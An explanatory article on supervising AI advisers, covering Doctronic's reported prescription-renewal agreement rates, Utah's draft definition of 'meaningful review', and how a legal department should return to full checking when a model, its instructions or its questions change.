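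A high agreement rate can look reassuring even when a few of the disagreements are the cases that matter most. Doctronic has reported 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events, but among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI. Those 13 are 0.6% of all requests, or at least 2.2% of those the AI completed, and the true rate depends on how many renewals the physicians reviewed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now examining the company's figures for the state.

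Reviewers may also lack the information needed to find an error. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who point out that public documents do not show that Doctronic has access to laboratory results, although some medicines on its list require blood tests. If the physicians reviewing its decisions have only the information the AI had, they could approve the same unsafe renewal, and their approval would improve the system's record.

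#### Whether a sample counts as review

Utah may soon distinguish in law between checking advice and monitoring an adviser. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that the state posted on November 24. Under the draft, "meaningful review" would require a clinician to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with the power to change it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or approving more outputs than the clinician has time to judge would not qualify.

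By this definition, only Nolla's first stage includes meaningful review. The app could still move on to the later stages, because the draft permits systems without such review under a temporary agreement with the state. The distinction is sensible because a patient whose prescription is outside the sample isn't protected by it, and has to rely on what earlier cases showed about the app.

### What should restore full checking

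A record describes one system answering one kind of question. When either changes, the department should decide which part of the record still applies.

A new model version, a rewritten set of instructions or a new legal database can affect any answer, so the department should return to full checking for every group of questions after each such change. When the department starts asking a new type of question, only that type needs full checks. If it begins to ask about employment law in Germany, the adviser's record on US employment law should not count towards the bound for German questions, but it remains valid for US questions. A change in the law has a similar effect, because answers that were right last year may now be wrong.

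If the department finds evidence of a slant, it should do more than add checks, because each slanted answer may look reasonable by itself. It should send the affected questions to counsel and repeat the test with swapped company names. It should also review the answers it accepted earlier, because it probably counted slanted advice as correct in the adviser's record.

The department may not notice when a vendor updates a model without changing its name, or when staff start asking harder questions because they trust the system. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates. The department can also test the system every week on the same 50 questions with known answers. This costs very little, and a sudden change in the answers would suggest that the vendor has altered something, even if none of the new answers is wrong.

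Utah's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* form similarly requires applicants to explain how a pilot would return to an earlier phase if its results worsened or someone was harmed. The draft law would also require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they are running. Without that record, nobody could tell which results came from the current version.

### When the model changes faster than the evidence arrives

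The department needs about five months of checks without a confirmed error to justify sampling. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, that leaves one month of lighter checking before the department has to start again. At a 0.5% error rate, that month saves about $7,000. A department of this size should expect to keep checking all advice on high-stakes questions.

A larger company with 20,000 similar questions a year would collect 412 checked answers in about a week. Ten legal departments with 1,000 questions each could do it in about two weeks by pooling their records, provided they used the same version of the adviser with similar instructions and asked similar questions. Collecting checked answers also remains worthwhile for the small department on low-stakes questions, because 70 take only about a month.

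Some of the old version's record can carry over to its successor. The list of topics the old version handled badly remains useful. The department can also put last year's 1,000 questions to the new version and review only the answers that changed. Suppose 40 did, and counsel finds that the new version corrects 25 of the old one's errors and gets 8 questions wrong that the old one got right, while both are wrong in different ways on the other 7. The new version then makes 17 fewer errors on the 1,000 questions, so if the old version's error rate was 5%, the new one's is about 3.3%. The comparison costs at most $80,000 and takes days instead of months, but it can't reveal errors that nobody found in the old version and that the new version repeats.

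The department could also give the old record partial credit when it calculates the new bound. If it counts each clean check of the old version as a quarter of a check, 400 of them count as 100, and the new version needs another 312 instead of 412. The department has to judge how much weight to use. It might count the old checks at more than a quarter after a minor update that leaves nearly every past answer unchanged, but it should not count them at all if it switches to a different vendor's model.

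The department should retest its confidence thresholds and detection rates for each new version of the adviser. If a checker caught 70% of the old version's errors but catches only 40% of the new one's, it will report fewer errors even if the adviser has not improved. The department would then relax its checks because the checker was missing more errors. To avoid this, counsel should audit a few answers that the checker has passed, especially in the first months of a new version.

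If the vendor allows it, the department can keep using the old version while it tests the new one on the same incoming questions. Because the department acts only on answers from the old version, whose record it knows, the new version can build up a record without putting any decision at risk. Vendors eventually withdraw old versions, so the department should start this comparison as soon as a successor appears.
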